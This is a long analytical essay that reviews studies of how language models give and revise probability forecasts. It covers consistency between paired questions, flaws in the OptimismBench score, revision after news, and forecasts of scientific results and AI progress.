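Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They gave each model a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. They asked 14 such questions per stock, each in a separate session. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33% for two neighbouring ranges, which add up to 78.33%, but gave 81.67% for the two ranges combined.

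The average guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from $0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to $0.20 for Mistral Small 3.2. The Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two measures ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.91.

Some of that agreement follows from the arithmetic, because the Brier score covers all 14 questions, which form seven pairs of opposites. With the earlier answers of 70% and 60%, the squared errors are 0.09 and 0.36 if the event happens, which average 0.225. Answers of 55% and 45% would have averaged 0.2025. If the event doesn't happen, the averages are 0.325 and 0.3025. The inconsistency adds 0.0225 to the average in both cases. A pair that sums to 120% adds 0.01, which is half the difference between the best and worst models' Brier scores. Inconsistent models were therefore bound to score somewhat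 worse on this test, even if they knew as much about shares as the others.

The follow-up experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent of the 15 models. Adding an irrelevant remark to the question, such as the user having had coffee that morning, made its answers significantly less consistent. "My gut says the probability is around 70%" was among the additions that reduced consistency most. 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions, so randomness alone doesn't explain the inconsistency. Asking about an event and its opposite in the same message helped, and asking all 14 questions at once removed nearly all of the inconsistency. The model can evidently make its probabilities agree when it gives them together, but most people ask a chatbot only one question, so they can't tell whether its answer to the opposite question would be consistent.

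### Sixteen models and sixty pairs of questions

If a model's answers about success and failure don't sum to 100%, the direction of the error might reveal something about the model. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, use it to measure optimism. They wrote 60 short scenarios about exams, businesses, health habits and similar matters. In one, a student has attended most classes but finds some topics unfamiliar. The model gives the probability that the student will pass and, separately, the probability that the student won't. The score is

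score = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

A positive score counts as optimistic and a negative one as pessimistic. Cho and Koshiyama tested 16 models from eight companies, and 14 were optimistic, with average scores from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The other two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were pessimistic, with average scores of −5.1 and −7.7.

As a control, they added 15 items that state the probability or make it easy to work out, such as a graduate programme that accepts 25% of applicants. Every model scored 0 on these, meaning no discrepancy. The models can therefore subtract from 100 when they have a number to start from, and the discrepancies appear only when they have to estimate the number themselves.

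The scores were also stable. Changing the temperature moved them by less than a point, so the ranking barely changed. Across 17 models and six languages, scores varied nearly five times as much between models as between languages for the same model. The scores therefore reflect some property of the model rather than a quirk of one prompt.

### Optimism, or agreeing with the question

The trouble is what the score measures. Remove the brackets from the formula and it becomes

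score = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

The score stays the same if the two answers are swapped. A model that gives a start-up a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure scores −15, and so does a model that gives it a 15% chance of success and a 70% chance of failure. The first pair is the paper's opening example of a distortion, and by the paper's convention it is pessimistic, even though it gives success the higher probability. The same problem occurs in an appendix example, where GPT-5.4 gave a student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing. Cho and Koshiyama call this response, which scores −8, pessimistic.

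The score also misses real optimism. The paper describes optimism bias in people as overestimating good outcomes and underestimating bad ones. Suppose 60% of students like this one pass. A model that assigns 80% to passing and 20% to not passing makes both errors, but they cancel and it scores 0.

A model gets a high score when the probabilities it gives the two outcomes are too high in total. An optimistic model could do this if it overrated success by more than it underrated failure. So could a model that tends to agree with whatever outcome the question names. Psychologists have long known that people tend to agree with a question, and they call this acquiescence bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for it in models and found that putting questions in a yes-or-no form significantly changed their answers, but this result doesn't show that models overrate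 named outcomes when they give probabilities.

Cho and Koshiyama partly deal with this by splitting the score into two parts, which measure how far the average answers about success and about failure each lie from 50%. Classic optimism would put success above 50% and failure below it. They publish both parts for six models, from a smaller pilot run. The last column of the next table, which isn't in the paper, averages the model's direct answer about success with the one implied by its answer about failure, so that a habit of agreeing equally with both questions cancels out.

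| Model | Success | Failure | Score | Chance of success, averaged over both questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | 49.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | 46.7% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | 51.3% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | 46.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | 47.3% |

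None of the six models fits the pattern of classic optimism. Four of them, including GPT-5.4, assign a higher probability to failure than to success. Sonnet, supposedly a pessimist, is slightly more optimistic in the last column than Haiku and Gemini Pro, which both count as optimists, although differences this small mean little. The models' scores span 21 points, while the last column spans five, so most of the difference between their scores comes from their tendency to assign a high probability to whichever outcome they are asked about.

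Cho and Koshiyama recognize this for GPT-5.4-mini, writing that its score comes from "joint inflation rather than directional optimism", but they still list it among the 14 optimists. The paper doesn't give the two parts of the score for the other ten models, including the one with the highest score, so it doesn't show whether those models are optimistic.

Even the two parts can't show whether a model is too optimistic, because the scenarios are invented and have no true answer. Being close to 50%, the middle of the scale, doesn't make an estimate accurate, although Cho and Koshiyama call Sonnet's estimates of failure nearly accurate for that reason. If 30% of such plans fail in real life, an estimate of 48.9% is far too pessimistic.

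Asking similar paired questions about neutral outcomes would help separate the two explanations. If a model's probabilities for a bus arriving with an odd and an even number of passengers also summed to 113%, optimism couldn't be the cause. Testing the model on scenarios with known frequencies would then show whether its estimates of success are too high.

### Post-training, one added sentence and a warning

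Some of the paper's other findings still hold when the score is read as a measure of inconsistency. The most useful comes from Cho and Koshiyama's comparison of 11 open models before and after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The score fell by 6 to 16 points in all five models from Alibaba's Qwen family and rose by 15 to 41 points in all four from Meta's Llama family. It rose by 54 points in a small Gemma model from Google and fell by 3 points in a Mistral model.

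Post-training clearly changes how a model's answers add up, and the direction of the change differs between model families. But the sign of the bias stayed the same in five of the 11 pairs, which doesn't fully support the paper's claim that post-training "sets the sign of the bias". Post-training also didn't reliably make the models more consistent, since the average score moved closer to zero in five pairs and further away in six. The comparison is less reliable for some models because the versions without post-training often failed to give a usable answer. The Mistral version gave one only 11% of the time, and two of the Llama versions about 60% of the time.

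In these results, two of the Qwen assistants scored −15.5 and −21.4, well below Opus and Sonnet. The paper's statement that pessimism appears only in Anthropic's largest models therefore holds only for the 16 models in the main comparison.

The effect of context doesn't depend on the score. Cho and Koshiyama added one encouraging or discouraging sentence to a scenario, for example that the student had already answered several practice questions correctly. Estimates differed between the encouraging and discouraging versions by 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Sonnet. This is a large effect for one sentence, but it isn't necessarily an error, because correct practice answers are a good reason to expect a pass. Without known outcomes, we can't tell how much the estimate should have risen. The effect of the coffee remark in Andrews and Sarkar's test is better evidence of a fault, because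 the remark was irrelevant to the stock.

In the last experiment, Cho and Koshiyama warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and asked it to correct for this. The model's average estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0%, a drop of 3.6 points before rounding. They compare this drop with the model's score of +10.0 and conclude that the warning removed about a third of the bias.

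That comparison is between a change in the average answer and a score that is the sum of two answers, minus 100. If the average covers both kinds of question, a drop of 3.6 points in each answer would lower the score by about 7 points, or 70%. If the average covers only the questions about success, the effect on the score depends on how the answers about failure changed, which the paper doesn't report. A model that followed the warning perfectly would lower its estimates of success and raise its estimates of failure, so its score might not change. The comparison therefore doesn't support the figure of a third or the conclusion that the bias resists warnings.

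Cho and Koshiyama also applied the formula to advice, in a pilot with seven models. They asked each model how strongly it would recommend an action and, separately, its alternative. Six of the seven had negative scores, as low as −70, which they interpret as caution. But the two ratings needn't sum to 100, because an adviser who thinks both options are poor can consistently rate each at 20.

Two further tests in the paper avoid these problems because they follow from the rules of probability or the order of the evidence. Five models rarely rated "A and B" as more likely than A alone, with failure rates from 0% to 10%. They did much worse when a scenario's evidence grew stronger step by step, moving the probability in the wrong direction in 28% to 33% of the comparisons in English.

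### Consistent and still wrong

Paleka and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o-mini's forecasts more accurate by making them more consistent. They asked it related questions and replaced its answers with the nearest set of probabilities that were consistent with each other. The new forecasts were more consistent under the rules used to adjust them, but not reliably under other rules, and they weren't reliably more accurate.

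In the bill example, changing 70% and 60% to 55% and 45% is certain to improve the average score over the two questions. But usually only one of the questions matters. If that question is whether the bill will pass, and it does pass, the change has made the forecast worse by lowering it from 70% to 55%.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found the same problem with a newer model. They had GPT-5.1 search the web and forecast nearly 1,600 events, along with their opposites and other related outcomes. The probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but the total was typically off by about 22 points. They then showed GPT-5.1 each group of related forecasts and asked it to reconcile them. It removed every inconsistency, but its Brier score on the original questions got 4% worse.

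A second method did improve both consistency and accuracy. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model to revise the forecasts after reading the reasoning behind each of them. The inconsistency between forecasts for events and their opposites fell by 89%, and the Brier score improved by 9.3%. The gain in accuracy seems to have come mostly from the extra evidence in that reasoning, not from consistency. When the researchers stopped rewarding consistency in training, the Brier score still improved by 9.7%. When they removed the written reasoning, the improvement shrank to 2.7%.

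*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training *OpenForecaster*, a small model, to forecast cut its sure-win violations, in which a bettor could profit from its probabilities whatever happened, by 15% overall. But its answers about events and their opposites became less consistent.

A forecaster can also pass every check and be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone who is certain that all share prices will rise by exactly 150%. A less obvious case is the over-extrapolating forecaster from the earlier trend example. After a value of 10, it forecasts 7, so it gives a 50% chance that the next value will be above 7 and a 50% chance that it won't. These add up to 100%, and its answers about every other range would also be consistent, because they all come from a single distribution. But with the true persistence of 0.2, the chance of a value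 above 7 is only 11%. Finding that mistake requires comparing the forecasts with outcomes, because questions about opposites, rewordings and combinations can't expose it.

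## Forecasts revised after news arrives

A forecaster whose probabilities all agree with each other can still react badly to news. The right reaction depends on how much likelier the news is if the event is coming than if it isn't, and Bayes' rule turns that comparison into a new probability. The rule is simplest in odds, which are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

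new odds = old odds × (chance of the news if the event is coming ÷ chance of the news if it isn't)

Suppose a forecaster gives a planned merger a 20% chance of going through. A newspaper then reports that the two boards have met, and such a report is three times as likely if the merger will go through as if it won't. Multiplying the odds by three raises them from 0.25 (20 to 80) to 0.75, a probability of 43%.

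Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 such mergers, 20 go through. If a report like this appears for 12 of those 20 and for 16 of the 80 that fail, then 12 of the 28 mergers with a report go through, or 43%. Of the 72 without a report, 8 go through, so the forecast should fall to 11% if no report appears.

A forecaster who jumped to 75% would be moving too far. That would be right from a starting point of 50%, but it ignores how rarely these mergers succeed. Going only to 25% would be too small a move, because it treats the report as only a third more likely when a merger is coming than when one isn't. A second newspaper's report should raise the forecast to 69% if its reporter found the story independently, but leave it at 43% if the reporter copied the first report.

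### News that helped in some domains and hurt in others

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested whether news improves models' forecasts. They collected about 10,000 questions from January to July 2025 from the forecasting sites Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold. They removed little-traded questions and had a model screen out trivial ones, such as "Daily coinflip", which left 392. They tested models on 150 of these, 25 in each of six domains.

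GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered every question twice, first with only the question and its date, then with up to ten news snippets from before that date as well. In the next table, the accuracy columns combine all four models, so they show correct answers out of 100. The other columns are for GPT-5 alone.

| Domain | Correct, no news | Correct, with news | Brier, no news | Brier, with news | ECE, no news | ECE, with news |
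|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 85 | 80 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Technology | 68 | 58 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Politics | 67 | 68 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Entertainment | 63 | 49 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Sports | 52 | 59 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Finance | 47 | 59 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The models did far better on geopolitics than on finance, but this may not reflect skill. If few of the geopolitical events happened, a forecaster who always answered "no" would also have done well. Karkar and Chopra don't give the base rate for each domain.

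News made little difference overall, with 382 correct answers out of 600 without it and 373 with it. The changes within domains are larger but uncertain, because all four models answered the same 25 questions in each one. Three or four misleading sets of snippets could account for the whole drop in entertainment. The calibration figures are even noisier, because 25 forecasts are too few to reliably distinguish an ECE of 0.20 from one of 0.14.

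Some of GPT-4.1's Brier scores can't be right. Without news, it answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly. If its probabilities matched its answers, its score could be no worse than 0.34, but the paper reports 0.40. The scoring may have counted confidence in a "no" as confidence in a "yes", as probably happened in Nel's study.

Other tests also give mixed results. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, gave a small model real news on 500 questions where only 15% of the events happened. The news raised its average forecast from 0.33 to 0.49, which worsened its Brier score from 0.159 to 0.250, even though the model got slightly better at distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, let models research Polymarket events and revise their forecasts at successive dates. Research tools improved the Brier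 scores of all 12 models, and forecasts improved most when the most new evidence arrived. Every model still did worse than the market.

### Three ways that news misled the models

Karkar and Chopra also read the models' reasoning and describe three kinds of failure: models gave recent headlines too much weight, treated rumours as settled policy, or misunderstood the question because of the snippets. For example, one question was whether applications to MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. After reading snippets about the Mid-America Trucking Show, the model answered about the show instead. They don't count how often each failure occurred.

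Karkar and Chopra illustrate giving headlines too much weight with a question from 11 June 2025 about whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 two days later. Without news, the model put the chance at 34%. After reading that the index was back at about 6,000 and that analysts had become more optimistic, it raised the chance to 54%. The index didn't finish above 6,050, and they call the revised forecast an overconfident bet.

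One miss is little evidence that a 54% forecast was poor, and the size of the revision is easy to justify. Without news, the model didn't know the index's current level, so it considered several possibilities and gave a chance of 50% to 65% if the index was already at 6,000 or more. Once it learned that the index was at about 6,000, a forecast of 54% followed from that earlier estimate.

The forecast was probably still too high, apparently because the model's estimate was already too high before it read any headlines. The index had to rise by about 0.8% in two trading days. If its daily changes have a standard deviation of 1%, which is fairly typical, the chance of that is about 28%.

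The rumour example is less reliable. According to the main text, the model switched from "no" to "yes" on whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. But in the appendix it answers "no" both times, and its probability of "yes" rises from 12% to 42%. Some rise was reasonable, because the news reported tariffs already as high as 145%. The main text also attributes the change to headlines from late April and May, which the model shouldn't have seen because it was answering as of 11 April.

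### Comparing revisions with a crowd's

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026) used human forecasters as their standard in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, because a sensibly revised forecast can still turn out wrong. Their test, EVOLVECAST, has 203 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, each with at least 100 human forecasts. They treated each new comment on a question as a sign that something might have happened, searched for articles from the week before, and kept the one most similar to the comment. This gave them 1,613 question-article pairs.

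Yuan and colleagues had a model forecast an event twice, first as of the question's opening date, without news, and then as of the date of a news article, with a short excerpt from it. They compared the change in the model's forecast with the change in the Metaculus community forecast between the same dates.

The researchers measured the model's confidence in two ways. In one, the model gave a score from 1 ("extremely unlikely") to 10 ("almost certain"). In the other, it answered "yes" or "no", and the researchers averaged the probabilities it had assigned to the pieces of text in its answer. Those probabilities measure how likely the model was to produce that text, which may differ from the probability it would give for the event if asked.

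The researchers tested three small reasoning models from DeepSeek, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the ordinary versions of the same models. The reasoning models' scores moved in the same direction as the crowd 25%, 35% and 34% of the time, and the text probabilities gave nearly the same results. Choosing at random among up, down and no change would match the crowd a third of the time. When the researchers simply asked which way the news should move the forecast, the largest model matched the crowd 49% of the time.

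### Were the models too cautious?

Yuan and colleagues conclude that models tend to revise their forecasts too little. The best evidence is that the two larger reasoning models usually chose "no change" when asked for a direction. The smallest model often chose "up" even when the crowd's forecast had fallen or stayed the same. Giving the larger models all the news since the question opened made them choose "up" more often when the crowd's forecast hadn't risen.

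The evidence about the size of revisions is weaker. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), a later study of how models revise probabilities, notes that Yuan and colleagues' main text doesn't directly compare how far models and humans moved. Yuan and colleagues report squared errors equivalent to a typical gap of about 15 percentage points between a model's change and the crowd's, but a model could produce that gap by moving either too far or too little.

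Another problem with the measurements is that a model using a ten-step score can only move by about 10 percentage points at a time, while any change in the crowd's forecast counts as a move. If the crowd goes from 31% to 33%, a model that sensibly keeps its score at 3 is marked wrong on direction.

The researchers also convert the crowd's probability, P, into a reference value:

reference = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = ln(P / 0.5) / ln 2

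This conversion leaves 50% unchanged but turns 100% into 73%. A crowd that moves from 70% to 90% moves from 62% to 70% on the converted scale, so a model that made the same revision would appear to overreact. The paper also defines P as the probability of the correct outcome. If the researchers followed that definition on questions that resolved "no", a fall in the event's probability would count as a rise, and models that moved the right way would be marked wrong.

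The comparison would be unfair even with a perfect scale, because the crowd could read everything published between the two dates while the model received one excerpt. A smaller revision by the model may therefore have been justified. Some of the news may also have been in the models' training data, whose end date the developers haven't disclosed. An article should not change a model's forecast if the model had already learned the same news in training.

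### An agent that doubted its own calculation

More recent examples of caution come from FutureSearch, a company that sells forecasts. *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) describes an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 that had to estimate the probability, as of October 2025, that more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's mayoral election. The agent noted that 1.1 million had voted in the primary and that general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many voters, which implies 1.34 million. It called the ratio unstable and gave a probability of 25%, but more than 2 million people voted.

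Schwarz thinks the agent backed away from a correct conclusion. The agent was right to distrust the ratio, because turnout was more than 1.8 times the primary's and its calculation was far off. But that doesn't justify a probability of 25%, because if the best estimate is slightly above the threshold, more uncertainty should move the probability closer to 50%, not far below it.

In two other cases, the agent described how an event could happen and then gave it a low probability. It gave 8% to the UN Security Council adopting a ceasefire resolution without an American veto, and 10% to the United States or Venezuela confirming direct contact between their governments. Both events happened. In a fourth case, the agent was overconfident. It gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would lose at least 8% of its value by the end of the year, but the peso lost only about 5%.

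The examples come from an audit of 130 of the agent's worst forecasts, so they show that such errors occur but not how often. Even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, about one in ten events given a 10% chance would happen, and those forecasts would be among its worst. According to the article's subtitle, other agents are also too cautious, but Schwarz says only that FutureSearch couldn't rule this out for agents based on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each example is also a single forecast, so the examples don't show how the agent would revise a forecast after new information.

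### Do the findings conflict?

The three sources use different standards, and a model could fail all of them. Karkar and Chopra compare forecasts with outcomes, Yuan and colleagues compare forecast revisions with a crowd's, and Schwarz compares an agent's probability with its own reasoning.

The choice of examples also makes the conflict look sharper than it is. Raising the probabilities of the S&P 500 and tariff events looks like overreaction because those events didn't happen, while the low probabilities for the turnout, UN and Venezuela events look too cautious because those events did. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) has a similar problem. It reports that models given news and market prices were more cautious than the market, but the comparison covers only outcomes that came true. A forecaster who avoids extreme probabilities will look too cautious on those outcomes, even if the market was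 overconfident about the ones that didn't come true.

The type of question doesn't obviously explain the difference. Karkar and Chopra's main example of overreaction comes from finance, where news improved accuracy more than in any other domain.

There is better evidence that the size of a revision depends on the model. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) compared how people and models changed their beliefs after reading the same headlines. GPT 5.2's changes were close in size to people's, Gemma's were smaller, and Llama's were larger. The comparison measures how closely the models imitate people, so it doesn't show which of them revised correctly.

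The strength of the news may also matter. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people evidence of 16 different strengths. People overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. The switch came where the evidence was about 1.8 times as likely to appear if the event was going to happen as if it was not. According to the fitted curve, people treat a ratio of nine as if it were only five. A forecaster with this habit could overreact to a vague market story and underreact to an official announcement.

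Some models seem to behave similarly. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) reports that models with 8 to 12 billion parameters gave a summary about as much weight as a few dozen individual observations, whether it described 8 observations or 64. They therefore gave too much weight to the small sample and probably too little to the large one. A test that used only short summaries of small samples would find overreaction, even though the same models could underreact to summaries of large ones. In Cho and Koshiyama's test, one added sentence also moved models' estimates a long way, but the strength of the evidence in that sentence is unknown.

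### What a better test would need

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the same models weak and strong news about the same kinds of questions. *Hearsay or Fact?* comes close to part of this design, using single sentences that clearly raise or lower the chance of an event and varying the source, the wording and the form of the answer. Researchers could also simulate events to get evidence of known strength. They should also vary the order of the evidence, because *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that order affected models' verdicts in simulated trials.

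No one knows exactly how strong the evidence in real news is, but Augenblick and colleagues use a check that doesn't require this. They square every change in a forecast, including the final jump to 0 or 1 when the outcome becomes clear, and add up the squares. If the forecaster follows Bayes' rule, the total will average p(1 − p), where p is the starting forecast. In the merger example, that is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A forecaster that always moved half as far as it should would average 0.150, and one that always moved twice as far as it should would average 0.241.

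*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) warns that noise can make a rational agent appear to overreact on this check, just as it can with the error-revision coefficient. If each forecast varied randomly with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, this noise would add 0.02 to the total with every revision. Researchers would have to ask for each forecast several times, on a scale finer than ten steps, to measure the noise and subtract its effect.

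Another check is that the starting forecast should not predict the direction of the revision. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) found in *Martingale Score* that when models reasoned step by step about forecasting questions, higher starting probabilities usually led to slightly larger upward revisions. But a forecaster that always moves half as far as it should can pass this check, because its rises and falls still cancel out. The study also covers only the models' own reasoning, not their reactions to outside news.

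*FutureSim* (2026) already provides much of what a test with real news would need. It replays dated articles to agents based on recent models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and has 330 questions that resolved between January and March 2026, after the models' training data ended. Researchers could add repeated forecasts before and after each batch of news, and include days when nothing relevant happened. Agents would have to be free to leave a forecast unchanged on those days. *AlphaBet* (2026) gives this freedom to an agent that keeps a running summary of its beliefs, with the instruction "Do not force a probability change".

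## Forecasts of scientific results and AI progress

Many scientific results arrive with little public warning, so a forecaster has to judge what a field is about to achieve. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, using 17,429 questions they built from papers and AI test results that appeared between January 2024 and March 2026.

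### Turning papers into questions

The papers came from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and from lists of popular AI papers. The researchers looked up the earliest date on which each result was public, because a model may have been trained on a draft released months before a journal published it. GPT-4o turned the abstracts into questions, and Grok-3, from a different company, removed those that were vague or didn't match the abstract. A question was about the future for a given model if the result became public after that model's training data ended.

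A paper could yield up to four kinds of question. The model predicted whether someone would achieve the result by a given month, chose which of four approaches would achieve it, proposed its own approach, or predicted the month when the result would become public.

The next table gives accuracy on results that appeared after each model's training data ended. The calibration columns cover all the questions, including those about earlier results.

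| Model | Training data ends | Right approach (chance 25%) | Yes or no (chance 50%) | ECE, approach | ECE, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 79.2% | 49.1% | 0.031 | 0.204 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 69.9% | 52.6% | 0.014 | 0.216 |
| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 58.9% | 48.0% | 0.316 | 0.247 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 53.0% | 51.9% | 0.346 | 0.213 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | June 2024 | 46.6% | 52.6% | 0.369 | 0.232 |
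| Llama 3.3 | December 2023 | 43.4% | 45.3% | 0.391 | 0.309 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude were good at picking the approach, and their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. On the yes-or-no questions, GPT-5.4's confidence averaged 70%, but it was right half the time.

The correct option came from a real paper and GPT-4o made up the other three, so a model might recognise the real approach without predicting it. When the models had to propose an approach themselves, even GPT-5.4 scored only 3.3 out of 10 for how well its proposals matched what the scientists had done.

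### Habitual answers

Every original yes-or-no question describes a result that happened, so a model that always answers "yes" would get them all right. Wu and colleagues therefore altered the claims to make the right answer "no". One original question asked whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a new kind of drug strengthens the painkilling effect of morphine and fentanyl in mice without making their side effects worse. The altered version asked whether they would show the drug's chemical preference without the stronger painkilling. GPT-5.4 got both wrong, answering "no" to the first and "yes" to the second.

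| Model | Originals right | Altered versions right | All questions pooled | Average of the first two columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17.6% | 77.6% | 51.8% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4o | 19.0% | 76.6% | 51.9% | 47.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.6% | 70.0% | 51.3% | 48.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46.7% | 49.2% | 48.1% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.5% | 39.7% | 49.9% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 93.2% | 9.2% | 45.3% | 51.2% |

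GPT-5.4 answered "yes" to 63.5% of the claims that came true and 60.3% of the altered ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Answering "yes" at random 62% of the time would have done about as well.

Wu and colleagues use the pooled figure as their corrected score, which gives GPT-5.4 49.9%. But pooling still favours models that tend to say "no", because there were 3,656 altered questions and 2,755 originals. A model that always said "no" would score 57%. Averaging the two columns gives both sets of questions equal weight, so a model that always gave the same answer would score exactly 50%. It also moves Llama from last place up to second and GPT-OSS from second place down to last, although every model stays close to chance.

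The "no" answers are doubtful. Grok-3 only had to confirm that the abstract didn't directly support the altered claim, which doesn't show that the claim is false. One altered question asked whether researchers would show that interactions between metals dominate in catalyst particles smaller than 2 nanometres. The abstract doesn't mention that limit, but it states that the theory covers single atoms, so "yes" is a defensible answer.

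GPT-5.4's results with unrestricted web search point to the same problem. Its Brier score on a sample of the originals fell to about 0.02 because it could find the paper. On the altered versions, its score rose to about 0.5, far worse than answering 50% every time. Either the model overlooked the added conditions or some of the "no" labels are wrong, and neither would be a failure to predict scientific results.

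Most of GPT-5.4's yes-or-no questions weren't forecasts, because 4,577 of the 6,411 were about results published before its training data ended. It got 50.3% of those right and 49.1% of the questions about later results. Since its accuracy was nearly the same on both, the model may have struggled more with the questions themselves than with predicting the future.

### Dates that cluster around mid-2025

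For the date questions, the score is e^(−0.1 × months off), so an exact answer gets 1 and an answer seven months off gets 0.50. Llama 3.3, the weakest model at picking the approach, scored highest, at 0.500, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.270.

Llama's predictions were heavily concentrated around mid-2025, and the true dates ran from January 2024 to March 2026. If the true dates were spread evenly over those 27 months, someone who answered "June 2025" to every question would score 0.53 and be within a year of the truth 81% of the time, compared with 75% for Llama. Llama's answers could therefore look skilful because they clustered around a date that happened to fall within the period the questions covered.

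Wu and colleagues make a similar comparison with a forecaster who always gives the average date of the results that came after a model's training data ended. This forecaster beats all six models, scoring from 0.578 on Llama's questions to 0.857 on GPT-5.4's. The 0.857 is so high mainly because GPT-5.4's remaining questions covered only seven months. The comparison shows how well a constant answer can score, but it doesn't show that the task was easy, because no real forecaster could have known the average in advance.

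All six models also tended to give dates that were too late, with median errors ranging from 4 months for Llama to 26 months for GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models' forecasts underestimate the pace of science. Part of this error comes from the choice of questions, because every date question was about something that had happened by March 2026. If 100 discoveries will arrive evenly over the next ten years, a forecaster might sensibly guess five years for each. A study after two years would include only the 20 earliest and find the guesses four years too late on average.

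Wu and colleagues let GPT-5.4, Claude and DeepSeek search material from before their training data ended when answering yes-or-no, approach and date questions about later results. GPT-5.4 and Claude didn't improve significantly on any of the three types, but DeepSeek improved on approaches and dates. People did better than GPT-4o when both had the same evidence about 100 AI results, scoring 73% against 52.5% on the yes-or-no questions. But the results were already public, and participants skipped a question only if they believed they recognised the result. GPT-4o was also the only model in the comparison.

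### What models forecast about AI

The study also includes forecasts about AI itself. In April 2026, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of agents that operate a computer, was 79.6%. Wu and colleagues asked the six models when the best score would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached that score in May, earlier than any of the six had predicted.

GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake when asked whether any system would reach 90% on Aider Polyglot, a test of code editing, by June 2025. It found top scores of about 85%, noted the "rapid improvement pace" and answered "yes", but Wu and colleagues list the correct answer as "no". The model had unrestricted web search at the time, so it could have looked up the result instead of extending a trend.

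The models also predicted the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The record without tools was 56.8% in April 2026. GPT-5.4's forecasts were 63% for October 2026, 72% for April 2027 and 74% for October 2027. DeepSeek R1's forecasts for the same dates were 59%, 64% and 62%, although a record on a fixed test cannot fall.

Such forecasts aren't easy to correct with a prompt. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told the blog Astral Codex Ten that when someone asks an AI forecaster to pretend it expects very fast AI progress, it raises its probabilities on every AI question without really working out what fast progress would imply.

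### Base rates and trends

People forecasting AI progress mostly start with either a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened, or a trend, where they measure how fast something is changing and extrapolate.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland forecast the share of American ride-hailing trips that would be in self-driving cars. The share was 0.27% at the end of 2024, and Mayland judged that it was doubling every year. He therefore forecast 2.2% for 2027, after three doublings, and 17.3% for 2030, after six. The median expert forecast for 2027 was 7.3%, which would require the share to triple every year. These forecasts depend heavily on the assumed growth rate, and a single year without growth would halve Mayland's figure for 2030.

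Another question was about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. By 2025, mathematicians had solved one. If solutions arrive at random at a rate of one every 25 years, then

chance of at least one solution in t years = 1 − e^(−t/25)

which is 4% for one year and 18% for five. Mayland objects that the problems are much older than the prize, at about 100 years on average. That makes roughly 700 years of waiting across the seven problems for one solution, and a chance of under 1% a year for the six that remained. The base rate therefore changes more than fourfold depending on when the count starts.

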